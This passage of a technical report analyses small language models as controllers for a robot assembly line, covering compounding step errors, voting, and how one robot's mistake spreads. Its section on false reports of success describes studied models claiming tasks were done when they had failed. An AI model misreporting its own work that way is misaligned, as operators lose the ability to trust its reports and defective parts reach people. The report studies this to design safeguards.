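Both models almost always picked the right function, but nearly one answer in five contained a mistake, most often a wrong value. On the four-robot line, a similar mistake would be choosing "drive screws" at the right moment but setting the wrong torque. Engineers can avoid much of this by building the values into each operation, so that the model chooses between "drive screws, product A" and "drive screws, product B" and never writes a number, although this makes the list of operations longer.

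The other three models produced no readable replies even after fine-tuning. Kavathekar and colleagues inspected 200 replies from models that had scored zero without training. Some replies contained the correct answer but then continued into a new, unrelated request. A model can therefore score zero because it failed to stop after the correct answer, which grammar-constrained output would largely prevent.

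Fine-tuning also made the models less sensitive to noise. When the team added a string of random characters to each request, the share of fully correct answers from DeepSeek-Coder fell from 47% to 34% with worked examples alone, but only from 81% to 79% after fine-tuning. A garbled part number in an event log is a similar but milder disturbance.

On a small device, most of the gain disappeared. Kavathekar and colleagues compressed the models to 4 bits per weight and ran 100 requests on a development kit with a smartphone processor. Only 41% of the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder's replies and 39% of Phi-3-mini's were readable, and 32% from each were fully correct. Since the share with the right function was almost as high as the share that was readable, compression seems mainly to have impaired the models' ability to follow the output format, not their ability to choose a function. DeepSeek-Coder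 took about a minute to reply and Phi-3-mini about two, much too slow for a robot with 30 seconds per part. An industrial computer would be faster, but the accuracy on the original hardware did not predict the accuracy on the device.

In a newer study, *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (October 2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose from a much longer list of 1,419 software tools. The model first splits a request into steps. For each step, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one. A request counts as a success only if the final set has no missing or extra tools.

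The trained models succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests, from smallest to largest. The largest scored only 3.9 percentage points higher than the smallest, despite having almost five times as many parameters. Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters and which the team prompted but did not train, reached 30.6% with the best of four methods. Training therefore mattered more than size, as it did for Mitsubishi Electric's product questions.

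These scores are far below the 99% for choosing functions in the earlier study, but the task was much harder. The model had to find several tools among more than a thousand and get the complete set right. Some of the reference answers may also have been debatable, since the original collection included redundant tools that Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out. A factory can avoid the hardest part of the problem by keeping its lists of operations short. Robot 2 on the invented line, for example, has four operations plus the options to wait or call a supervisor, and its controller chooses only one at a time.

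The test was easier than an assembly line in one respect. Zhou and colleagues assumed that no step of a request needs the result of another, and they scored the selected tools without regard to order. On the four-robot line, a model that selected adhesive, bearing and screws would get full marks under this scoring even if it put the screws in first.

### From single steps to complete plans

The order of operations matters much more in AssemPlanner, a planning system from the Tsinghua group that also wrote the review of industrial robotics cited earlier. In *AssemPlanner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to turn an instruction such as "assemble a pressure-reducing valve" into a complete list of steps with the parts, tools and locations for each. One of the system's several cooperating components answers questions about assembly processes. The team tested that component with GPT-4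 and DeepSeek-R1, which are both far too large for local factory hardware, and with other models.

The main test covered 19 connector-assembly tasks, which break down into 419 steps, or about 22 per task. Three industrial experts judged the plans. The results depended heavily on how many example plans the prompt contained:

| Examples in the prompt | Complete plan correct | Single steps correct | Locations correct | Objects correct |
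|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 85.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| One | 63.2% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| Two | 68.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 86.9% |

With two examples, the system got over 97% of the steps right, but only about 13 of the 19 plans were entirely correct. Roughly a dozen wrong steps spoiled the other six. The share of correct plans matters more because a factory builds whole products, and even a low rate of step errors leads to far more errors over a shift than in a single plan.

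In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model put recorded knowledge of the order into usable form but contributed very little of its own about the products. When the researchers removed the component that looks up assembly records, accuracy fell to zero on every measure, because the model invented processes for connectors it had no information about. When they removed the description of the workshop, no complete plan was correct and only 22% of the steps were.

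Even with the records available, the models sometimes got the next step wrong. In a text-only test, Zhang and colleagues asked 166 questions about the first step in an assembly and another 166 about the step after it. GPT-4 answered 100% and 98.8% of them correctly, while Llama 3 answered 87.4% and 92.8%. The record contains a definite answer to each question, and a short ordinary program could look it up without error, so there is good reason to keep such lookups out of the language model, particularly a weak one.

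The team also ran AssemPlanner's 12-operation plan for a pressure-reducing valve on a physical assembly line. They report that the robots completed the assembly, with consistent results over several trials. The trials showed that a sound plan can run on real machines, but they did not test a model choosing each operation during the work, because the system made its plan before the robots started.

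Waseem, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) tested live choices in *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line*, although in simulation and with GPT-4. Mobile robots carried parts between machines arranged in a row, with fewer robots than machines. At each step, the model received the condition of every machine and buffer (a short queue of parts between machines) and decided which machines the robots should serve. The team ran each test 25 times and measured throughput, the number of finished parts in a simulated eight-hour day.

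With two machines and one robot, GPT-4 produced about 45 parts, the same as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error in the simulation. Simple scheduling rules, such as serving machines in order of arrival, produced about 25. With four machines, two robots and random breakdowns, the trained controller produced 89 parts. GPT-4 produced fewer than that but more than the simple rules. It relied heavily on one robot and often left the other standing at the first machine.

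The language model's advantage over the simple scheduling rules may come from the priorities in its prompt rather than from its reasoning. The prompt stated exactly when each machine could be served and which machine had priority if several were available. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these rules without error, but Waseem and colleagues did not compare the model with such a program.

Throughput also isn't very sensitive to individual mistakes, because a poor choice may waste a little time without changing the total much. Waseem and colleagues found that GPT-4 occasionally replied in the wrong format and warned that this could cause failures in a real-time system. Their approach saved about two days of training compared with reinforcement learning, and an operator can change the prompt when a machine is added. These are advantages for a line that changes often, but using a small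 model would still require evidence that it can follow the same rules.

### How much a stronger model helps

The most recent robot results show that the most capable systems are improving quickly. In *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI agents control a robot through a visual workspace. The agent moves a virtual gripper, looks at the result and corrects it, and only then tells the real gripper to follow. Unlike a task controller, the agent decides where the gripper goes as well as what to do next.

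In simulation, each model attempted six table-top tasks ten times each. Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 43% of trials, Opus 4.8 in 65% and Fable 5 in 85%. Among OpenAI's, Terra 5.6 succeeded in 38%, Sol 5.6 in 73% and Astra 6 in 100%. On a physical mobile robot, Astra 6 completed 24 of 25 trials, including folding a towel and wiping a table. In the one failure, it grasped the stem of a lamp instead of the chain, which was the same silver colour.

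Sonnet and Terra, which Hu and colleagues call smaller models, are small only compared with the others. They are commercial models that run in data centres, and nobody could install one on a computer beside a robot. If models of that class succeed about 40% of the time, there is little reason to expect a 7-billion-parameter model to do this job well now. Hu and colleagues, however, expect smaller and cheaper models to reach similar performance as the technology improves.

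Two results are more encouraging for small task controllers. In the hardest simulated task, which required balancing two blocks on a third, every agent worked out the right strategy, but most failed because they couldn't place the blocks to within about 8 millimetres. A task controller doesn't need that precision, because the programmed operations supply it. The visual workspace also made a large difference to every model except Astra 6, which succeeded 93% of the time without it. Weaker models evidently gain more from a well-designed interface, which engineers can control on a factory line.

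The strongest models were slow, however. The four-robot line needs a decision every 1.9 seconds, while each attempt had a time limit of one hour, or two hours for the longest task. Most of the successful attempts took far less time than that.

### Five kinds of error

An overall accuracy figure doesn't tell an engineer what will go wrong on the line. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark for five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, separates several faults in a single call: unreadable format, wrong tool, missing arguments, wrong values and extra arguments. A robot line also needs categories for the sequence of calls. The following five cover most of the mistakes a task controller can make:

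| Error | Example on the four-robot line | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Pressing in the bearing before applying adhesive | Zhang and colleagues mention deviations in sequence but give no count |
| Omission | Skipping the adhesive check | Zhou and colleagues count missing tools as failures, together with extra ones |
| Repetition | Applying adhesive twice to one housing | Kavathekar and colleagues saw models give a correct answer and then continue with another request |
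| Wrong parameter | Driving the screws with the wrong torque | Kavathekar and colleagues found 91–92% of values correct after fine-tuning |
| Wrong response to an exception | Restarting a jammed press instead of calling a supervisor | Xia and colleagues found 3–69% correct before fine-tuning in small models, and 91–97% after it in the two that remained usable |

Only the last two rows have usable figures, and they come from different models doing different tasks. The tests also made parameter errors easier to count than ordering errors, so the figures don't show that parameter errors are more common on a factory line.

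One mistake can lead to another. If the controller skips the adhesive and goes on to the bearing, it has both omitted an operation and broken the correct order. Engineers should record the first wrong decision, since later ones may be sensible responses to the situation it created. They also need to check whether the model was at fault or responded correctly to incorrect information about the state of the line.

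Collisions in the shared zone are hard to place in the table because they depend on the commands to both robots. The Stuttgart test scored one command from one model at a time, so it could not detect two commands that were each correct but dangerous together. A line with several robots needs test cases that cover all their pending commands.

### Familiar exceptions and new faults

The high scores on exceptions are the most attractive of the Stuttgart results, because unplanned events are the main reason to use a live language model. But the overlap between training and test cases, mentioned earlier, makes these scores the weakest evidence. Llama-3-8B went from handling one exception correctly to handling 29, but this does not show that it can respond to events missing from both the procedures and the training data, as Xia and colleagues require.

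The team chose this because the machine repeats the same tasks most of the time, and they wanted to find out whether fine-tuning could teach a model to operate it. The test is fair for known faults, which probably cause most stoppages on a mature line. But a factory could also handle a known fault with a fixed rule, which would be easier to check.

Before fine-tuning, the exceptions were new to the models but not to the engineers, who word every event in advance. They had foreseen each reported condition well enough to describe it, even if the procedures did not specify a response. A test that begins with a written description of the fault does not show how the models would handle faults that no rule reports, such as a bearing that arrives upside down.

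The tool-selection study gives a better idea of how models handle unfamiliar material. Zhou and colleagues trained models on one collection of software tools and tested them, without further training, on a collection eight times as large that shared only about 9% of its tools with the first. The success rate fell from 38–42% to 24–26%. Some of that fall comes from the larger number of tools rather than their novelty. The 8-billion-parameter model still did more than twice as well as its untrained version, which had a success rate of 11%. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over. An engineer could reasonably hope for something similar with new faults, though choosing software tools is very different from dealing with a jammed press.

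A more informative factory test would use types of fault that were left out of training. Engineers could, for example, train the model on jams and missing parts, then test it on failed sensors. They could also change the names and positions of the equipment so that the model couldn't rely on remembered commands. For each case they would record whether the model found the right response, asked for help or moved a machine when it should not have. A model that recognised only half of the new faults but asked for help with the rest might be quite useful on a line, and it would be easier to trust near people than one that recognised 90% and improvised a response to the other 10%.

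## Why accuracy on one step does not carry over to a shift

The best small model in the Stuttgart test chose the right command in 97 cases out of 100. The four-robot line needs 1,920 decisions an hour, so a controller with the same step accuracy would get about 58 wrong every hour. How each decision affects the next determines how many parts those errors spoil and whether the error rate stays the same through the shift.

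### The compounding formula

Let p be the step accuracy. If p is the same for every decision, and each decision is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that two decisions in a row are both right is p × p, and the chance that n decisions are all right is pⁿ.

Each part on the four-robot line takes 16 decisions, so at p = 0.97 the chance that all of them are right is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61.

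Of the 120 parts made in an hour, about 74 would get 16 correct decisions and 46 would get at least one wrong one.

The formula also gives the length of run that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each decision has a 97% chance of being correct (p = 0.97), the chance of making no errors falls to one half (s = 0.5) after about 23 decisions (n), which the line makes in 43 seconds. For an even chance of an error-free hour, p has to be about 0.99964, or one error in 2,770 decisions. For an even chance of an error-free eight-hour shift, the error rate has to be about one in 22,000.

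| Step accuracy | Parts with all 16 decisions right | Errors per hour | Run with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 61% | 58 | 43 seconds |
| 99% | 85% | 19 | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.9 | 22 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 3.6 hours |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and stresses its encouraging side. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the error-free run ten times as long, even though the test score rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

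### Where the formula misleads

The derivation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent from one decision to the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the run. Neither assumption holds on an assembly line.

At 97% step accuracy, the 16 decisions for a part contain 0.48 errors on average. If no part ever had more than one error, 52% of parts would be error-free. If every part with an error had all 16 decisions wrong, 97% would be error-free. The formula's 61% lies between these limits, and only a test on complete parts can show the actual rate for a particular model.

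Errors also tend to concentrate on certain kinds of decision. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) makes this argument about the tokens in a long text, and uses two error rates: one for the few tokens that depend on distant context and another for the rest. The same calculation suits a robot line. Suppose that an hour contains 1,900 routine decisions with 99.99% accuracy and 20 exceptions with 91%, which was Llama-3-8B's score on exceptions after fine-tuning. The chance of an error-free hour is then

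0.9999¹⁹⁰⁰ × 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.827 × 0.152 ≈ 0.125.

The 20 exceptions do far more damage than the 1,900 routine decisions, so further work on the routine ones would gain very little.

The other assumption doesn't always hold, because some mistakes are easy to undo. If robot 2 waits when it could have moved, it can move at its next decision. But nobody can apply adhesive under a bearing that is already in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of recovery with a simple model. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and while an error is present, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into a permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show that removing errors can matter as much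 as avoiding them.

Language models can't be relied on to catch and correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes in successful ones.

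### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a text task that requires almost no skill. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model was therefore given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary). A task controller with a fixed recipe is in a similar position, because it mainly has to keep track of which step it is on.

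The team tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first word. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, the share would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

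Larger models generally lasted longer than smaller ones, even when their first-step scores were almost the same. A test of single decisions can therefore make an 8-billion-parameter model look as good as one four times its size, because the difference appears only in a long run.

The models remained almost perfect when they had to do only the lookup or only the addition, with no total to carry forward. Their accuracy declined slowly when they added given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else.

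### Self-conditioning

One wrong total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, against the model's own previous total. This score also fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

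Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suspect that training causes this, because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Larger models handled length better, but not planted errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse after a faulty one.

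Earlier mistakes had little effect on Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on. These models are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

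Later work suggests that reasoning protects a model less well in some situations. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems after showing them one or two wrong attempts at the same problem. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a number puzzle fell from 76% to 33% with one wrong attempt in the prompt, and to 23% with two. Accuracy still dropped substantially when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong.

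A task controller would be in this position if software rejected its command and queried it again with that command still in the prompt. It is probably better to query it again with a clean prompt and remove the rejected command from the list of permitted ones.

Fine-tuning on examples that contain mistakes may also help. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied ten models on text tasks, seven of them with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in the conversation rose from one to five. Training on conversations with planted mistakes improved results by 43–60% compared with the same training without them. The Stuttgart training examples would have given a model little practice in continuing after its own errors, but an engineer could add examples that do.

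### A fresh line state for each decision

The simplest way to keep old mistakes from causing new ones is to leave them out of the prompt. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer as they shortened the history. The method suits a running sum because the latest total contains everything the next step needs from earlier turns.

A snapshot of the line state can serve the same purpose if it is equally complete. Suppose robot 2 may apply adhesive a second time if the first check fails, but not a third. If the snapshot contains only "adhesive check failed", the model has no record of how many attempts came before and may repeat the operation indefinitely. The snapshot therefore needs an entry such as "adhesive attempts: 2".

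Software should keep this count, as an experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows. Qwen3-8B, running locally without reasoning, processed a series of text records and numbered its answers. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When Serval stated the true count before every later message, all 20 returned to the correct number within two steps.

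A single reminder was less dependable. In a related test, 5 of 15 runs never recovered after one. Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs, which is a good reason to keep other stations' events out of the prompt unless the decision depends on them. Counting records is much simpler than tracking an assembly line. Serval also supplied the true count, which on a line would have to come from sensors and the PLC.

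*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) appears to conflict with this advice, but its test and model both differ from the case considered here. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent function calls. It got the exact result in 21 of 34 completed runs, while another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced no result. The model succeeded only when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. It had to carry the intermediate values itself, whereas a factory can store them in ordinary software. With about 117 billion parameters in total, the model is also not small in the relevant sense, although it uses only about 5.5 billion for each token.

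Starting each decision from a fresh state prevents earlier replies from lowering p, which makes the compounding formula more reliable. It doesn't raise p above its starting value, and it makes the controller entirely dependent on the snapshot, since the prompt no longer contains a history that might reveal errors in the snapshot.

### Reasoning first, if there is time

Reasoning can raise accuracy on a single step. None of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested could handle two words per turn when answering directly, but all of them could with reasoning.

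The drawback is delay. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model on a mobile device generates at most 22.5 tokens per second, as calculated earlier, so a robot that needs a decision every 7.5 seconds has time for about 170 tokens. Sinha and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,000 per turn. When prompted to verify their previous total at every turn, the Qwen3 reasoning models improved very little and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

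A factory could reserve reasoning for exceptions. A jammed press has already stopped its station, so another 20 seconds of delay may matter little, and extra accuracy is most valuable for exceptions.

### Voting over repeated samples

Another way to use extra computing power is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B, using about as many tokens as a reasoned answer would have needed. Voting helped only slightly and did not match the gain from a larger model, let alone from reasoning.

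*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that runs in a data centre. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

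Each move was a separate request with a fresh prompt, which contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the samples are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³).

At p = 0.97 this gives 0.99997. On the four-robot line, the chance of an error-free hour would rise from practically zero to 94%, but the model would have to generate at least three times as many replies.

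The two studies' results probably differ because every sample for a turn in the running-sum test came from the same continuing conversation. The samples shared any mistakes already in that conversation, so they were likely to go wrong together. In the puzzle, the prompts contained no long history, and errors on ordinary moves were rare and scattered. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times.

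They also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. Grammar-constrained output would remove bad formatting as a warning sign. Voting also needs some randomness in the samples, which conflicts with always taking the most likely token.

### When every vote is wrong

A model that is right 97% of the time on average can still be usually wrong in some situations. Suppose it gives the wrong command nine times out of ten in 2% of situations and is right 98.8% of the time elsewhere. Voting would remove nearly all the scattered errors but would still choose the wrong command in the difficult 2%. The line would make about 38 errors an hour, compared with 58 without voting. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of situations in which a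 single vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

One move in the puzzle came close to this. It took 18 votes to settle, and in the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model had misread which end of a list was the top of a stack. A badly laid out snapshot of the line state could cause a similar misreading in every sample. Voting also cannot correct a snapshot that is false.

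*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, estimates how much such overlap costs. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples, N votes are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. Giving each sample a different problem-solving strategy seemed a natural way to reduce the overlap, but it didn't work in that study. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical requests about legal documents changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

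Having different models vote doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These were multiple-choice questions about law. Models choosing robot operations might make the same mistakes less often, but a factory would have to measure this before relying on their votes to be independent.

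Voting therefore helps most with routine decisions, which the model usually gets right already. It is less promising for exceptions. Llama-3-8B got nearly all the Stuttgart exceptions wrong before fine-tuning, so a vote among its answers would mostly have made the wrong ones look more certain.

A split vote can still serve as a warning. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best voting threshold depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. For robot 2, software could require a unanimous vote for `enter_shared_zone` and treat any disagreement as `wait`. But a unanimous vote would not prove that the zone was clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and found that models often agreed with themselves when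 they were wrong.

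## How one robot's error spreads along the line

The calculations above treat a wrong decision as a single error. On a line with several robots, a wrong decision can also spoil the work of later robots that decide correctly, because each robot builds on what the earlier ones did and reported.

### A dry joint, station by station

Suppose the adhesive nozzle of robot 2 on the invented line is blocked. The arm follows its programmed path around the bearing seat of housing H117, but no adhesive comes out. The motion controller signals that the path is complete. Robot 2's model skips the adhesive check, withdraws the arm and reports "H117: adhesive applied". The software copies this report into the line state.

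Robot 3's model receives a snapshot in which H117 has its adhesive and the shared zone is free. The model commands the press operation, which is the right choice for that snapshot, and Robot 3 presses in the bearing. Robot 4 drives the screws and unloads the part. The part looks like any other from outside because the bearing hides the dry seat.

The models for robots 3 and 4 made all eight decisions correctly, so testing those models on recorded snapshots would reveal nothing to fix. An interlock that enforces "adhesive before bearing" would also have failed to stop the press if it relied on the same line state.

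There is also little time to catch the mistake. A camera can detect the empty seat only until robot 3 presses the bearing, perhaps half a minute later. After that, someone has to test the joint under load or take the part apart to find the mistake. In a text task, by contrast, a false statement usually stays in the record, where a later agent or a person can still question it.

Software agents fail in a similar way. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, one agent commonly sent another a wrong belief about the state of the task, which then led to an action. The first symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. In one part of the sample, misread observations surfaced later than invented facts (after 8.5 steps, compared with 5), though the first figure is based on only ten cases. The dry joint resembles a misread observation more than an invented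 fact.

### Four routes between robots

An error spreads most directly through the part itself. A housing without adhesive goes to robot 3 regardless of what the software records, but it can affect only the robots that handle it.

An error in the line state can spread further. If a sensor misses one carrier, for example, the software may assign each later housing the history of the one before it. Every new entry is then wrong, even for good parts, until someone resets the record. Every controller whose prompt includes these entries works from false information.

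Models can also send each other messages, such as "seat done, go ahead". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lists hand-overs in ordinary language as a risk factor because they give an agent more ways to express a wrong output that appears valid. A form with fixed fields for part number, operation and result reduces this risk, but a model can still enter "applied" when there is no adhesive.

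The last route is through shared space and tools, and it requires no false information. If robot 2 stays in the shared zone too long, robot 3 has to wait. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a planner that reserves paths for robots one after another. Rerouting one robot changes the paths open to every robot planned after it, so the effect can reach robots that were never going to enter the affected area. Similarly, a shared screwdriver left at the wrong torque would pass the error to the next robot that used it.

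The error passed down the line in both the part, which lacked adhesive, and the line state, which showed that adhesive was present. Had the line state been correct, robot 3 would have waited for the adhesive. If the line state had instead shown a good seat as dry, robot 2 might have applied a second coat, which is a nuisance but easier to see. A faulty part is dangerous when its record allows the next operation to start.

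### Errors that stop the line and errors that pass through

Suppose instead that robot 3's model keeps outputting `wait` when the robot should press the bearing. Robot 2 soon finishes its housing and can't pass it on, which production engineers call blocking. Robot 4 has nothing to work on, which they call starvation. Within a minute or so the whole line stops, and anyone nearby can see that something is wrong.

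Deadlock is a stoppage in which each robot waits for another. For example, robot 2 may stay in the shared zone until its housing can move on to station 3, while robot 3 can't finish the housing already at station 3 until robot 2 leaves the zone. Waiting can be a reasonable choice for each model, but neither robot will ever move.

*DPBench* (2026) tests language models on the classic version of this problem, in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat, so if they all pick up the left fork at once, nobody can. When the philosophers acted one at a time, four of the six models tested had no deadlocks, although the sample was small enough that the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%. The models did worse when the philosophers acted simultaneously, and the results then depended on whether the models could communicate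 before claiming a fork, on the strategy in the prompt and on the size of the group. Although the puzzle is artificial, the remedy is familiar in factories, where a PLC can grant the shared zone to one robot at a time.

During a five-minute stoppage, the four-robot line makes 10 fewer parts. Five minutes of dry joints wastes 10 housings and 10 bearings, which then have to be found, and some may reach a customer. The production figures also look normal despite the dry joints, because the line still turns out 120 parts an hour. A controller that stops too often is therefore easier to correct than one that carries on too readily.

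### Ten bad parts in five minutes

A blocked nozzle stays blocked, so the error repeats on every housing until someone notices. If each of these parts is bad, their number is

bad parts = detection delay ÷ time per part.

The detection delay runs from the first bad part to the moment when the line stops making more. At 30 seconds a part, five minutes gives 300 ÷ 30 = 10 bad parts. The same error can be trivial or expensive depending on where the factory looks for it:

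| How the factory finds the dry joint | Detection delay | Bad parts |
|---|---|---|
| Camera at station 2, before the next housing | 30 seconds | 1 |
| Load test five minutes downstream | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Load test once an hour | up to 1 hour | up to 120 |
| Inspection at the end of an eight-hour shift | up to 8 hours | up to 960 |

There can be more suspect parts than bad ones. If an hourly test fails, the factory has to hold back every part made since the last good test, even if a nozzle blocked only five minutes ago.

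Isolated errors are harder to find than repeated ones. Suppose inspectors take apart one part in 20. They will find a fault that repeats on every part within 20 parts, but they will miss a single dry joint 19 times out of 20. If robot 2's model falsely reported adhesive on one part in 1,000, the line would make about one such part per shift, and the inspectors would find one roughly every 20 shifts. This is an argument for always taking the model's most likely token, which makes mistakes more likely to recur and so easier to catch by inspecting samples.

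### Buffers, branches and joins

A buffer reduces the harm from stoppages but makes silent errors worse. With 10 housings queued between robots 2 and 3, robot 3 can keep working for five minutes while someone clears the nozzle. But a dry housing also waits five minutes in the queue. If the first test comes after the press, robot 2 makes another 10 dry housings before the first one reaches the test. Engineers who add a buffer should put an inspection before it.

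The operations on the four-robot line form a simple chain, but many products have dependency graphs with branches and joins. At a branch, two or more operations depend on the same earlier one. If robot 1 loads a housing crookedly, one robot can then misapply the adhesive and another can misfit the connector. Faults in both branches suggest a cause in the operation they share, while faults in only one suggest a cause within that branch.

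At a join, one operation waits for several others. Suppose that a fifth robot prepares a cover, and robot 4 can drive the screws only when both bearing and cover are in place. If 2% of housings and 2% of covers have hidden faults, independently of each other, the share of bad finished parts is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%.

Most of these contain one good half, which the factory may have to scrap along with the bad one. A stoppage in either branch also starves robot 4, and the other branch then fills its buffer and becomes blocked. But a join gives the software two records to compare, and a housing that arrives with the wrong cover may expose a tracking error that would not show up in either branch alone.

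### False reports of success

The dry joint began with a report of work that had not been done. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a simulated household robot with one arm on a moving base. Each language model called functions to look around, move, grab and place objects, and ended a task by reporting success or failure. The simulator then checked where the objects really were.

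The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them. The true success rates were as follows:

| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects | Swap trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| Qwen3 Coder, 480 billion | 80% | 66.2% | 320 |
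| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | 306 |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, including the roughly 75 swaps that failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success after some of their failures. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false reports, but it ran far fewer trials and failed none of them. In some of the failures, the model refused to start because it took the task to be already finished.

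The robot's functions returned messages when a single action failed, for example when a shelf was occupied. But no software kept a record of the whole task, so the model had to track what had moved where. This setup resembles a line where the model writes its own entries in the line state.

The false reports also carried over into later runs. After each attempt, Shaji and colleagues stored a summary for the model to consult next time, labelled a success or failure by the model itself. As these summaries accumulated, Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swap, and the team suspects that failures labelled as successes were the cause. A factory would run the same risk if it fine-tuned a controller on the controller's own unverified reports.

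These were large models. The team had left out models of around 24 billion parameters because they could not chain the actions together or got stuck in endless output, so the study gives no rate of false reports for small models. It does show that a capable model's report is poor evidence that the work is done. The simulator could read the true position of every object, but a factory needs a sensor for each fact that has to be confirmed.

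### How far a false statement travels in text

A false report can spread if other models accept it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in teams of three or four language-model agents and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. The teams worked on text tasks, using six common software frameworks. In some frameworks the agents worked in a chain, while in others they reported to a central supervisor or read a shared conversation.

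In five of the six frameworks, the statement reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, a chain, it reached an average of 89.2% of agents. Some teams included a reviewer, but that alone did not reliably stop the spread.

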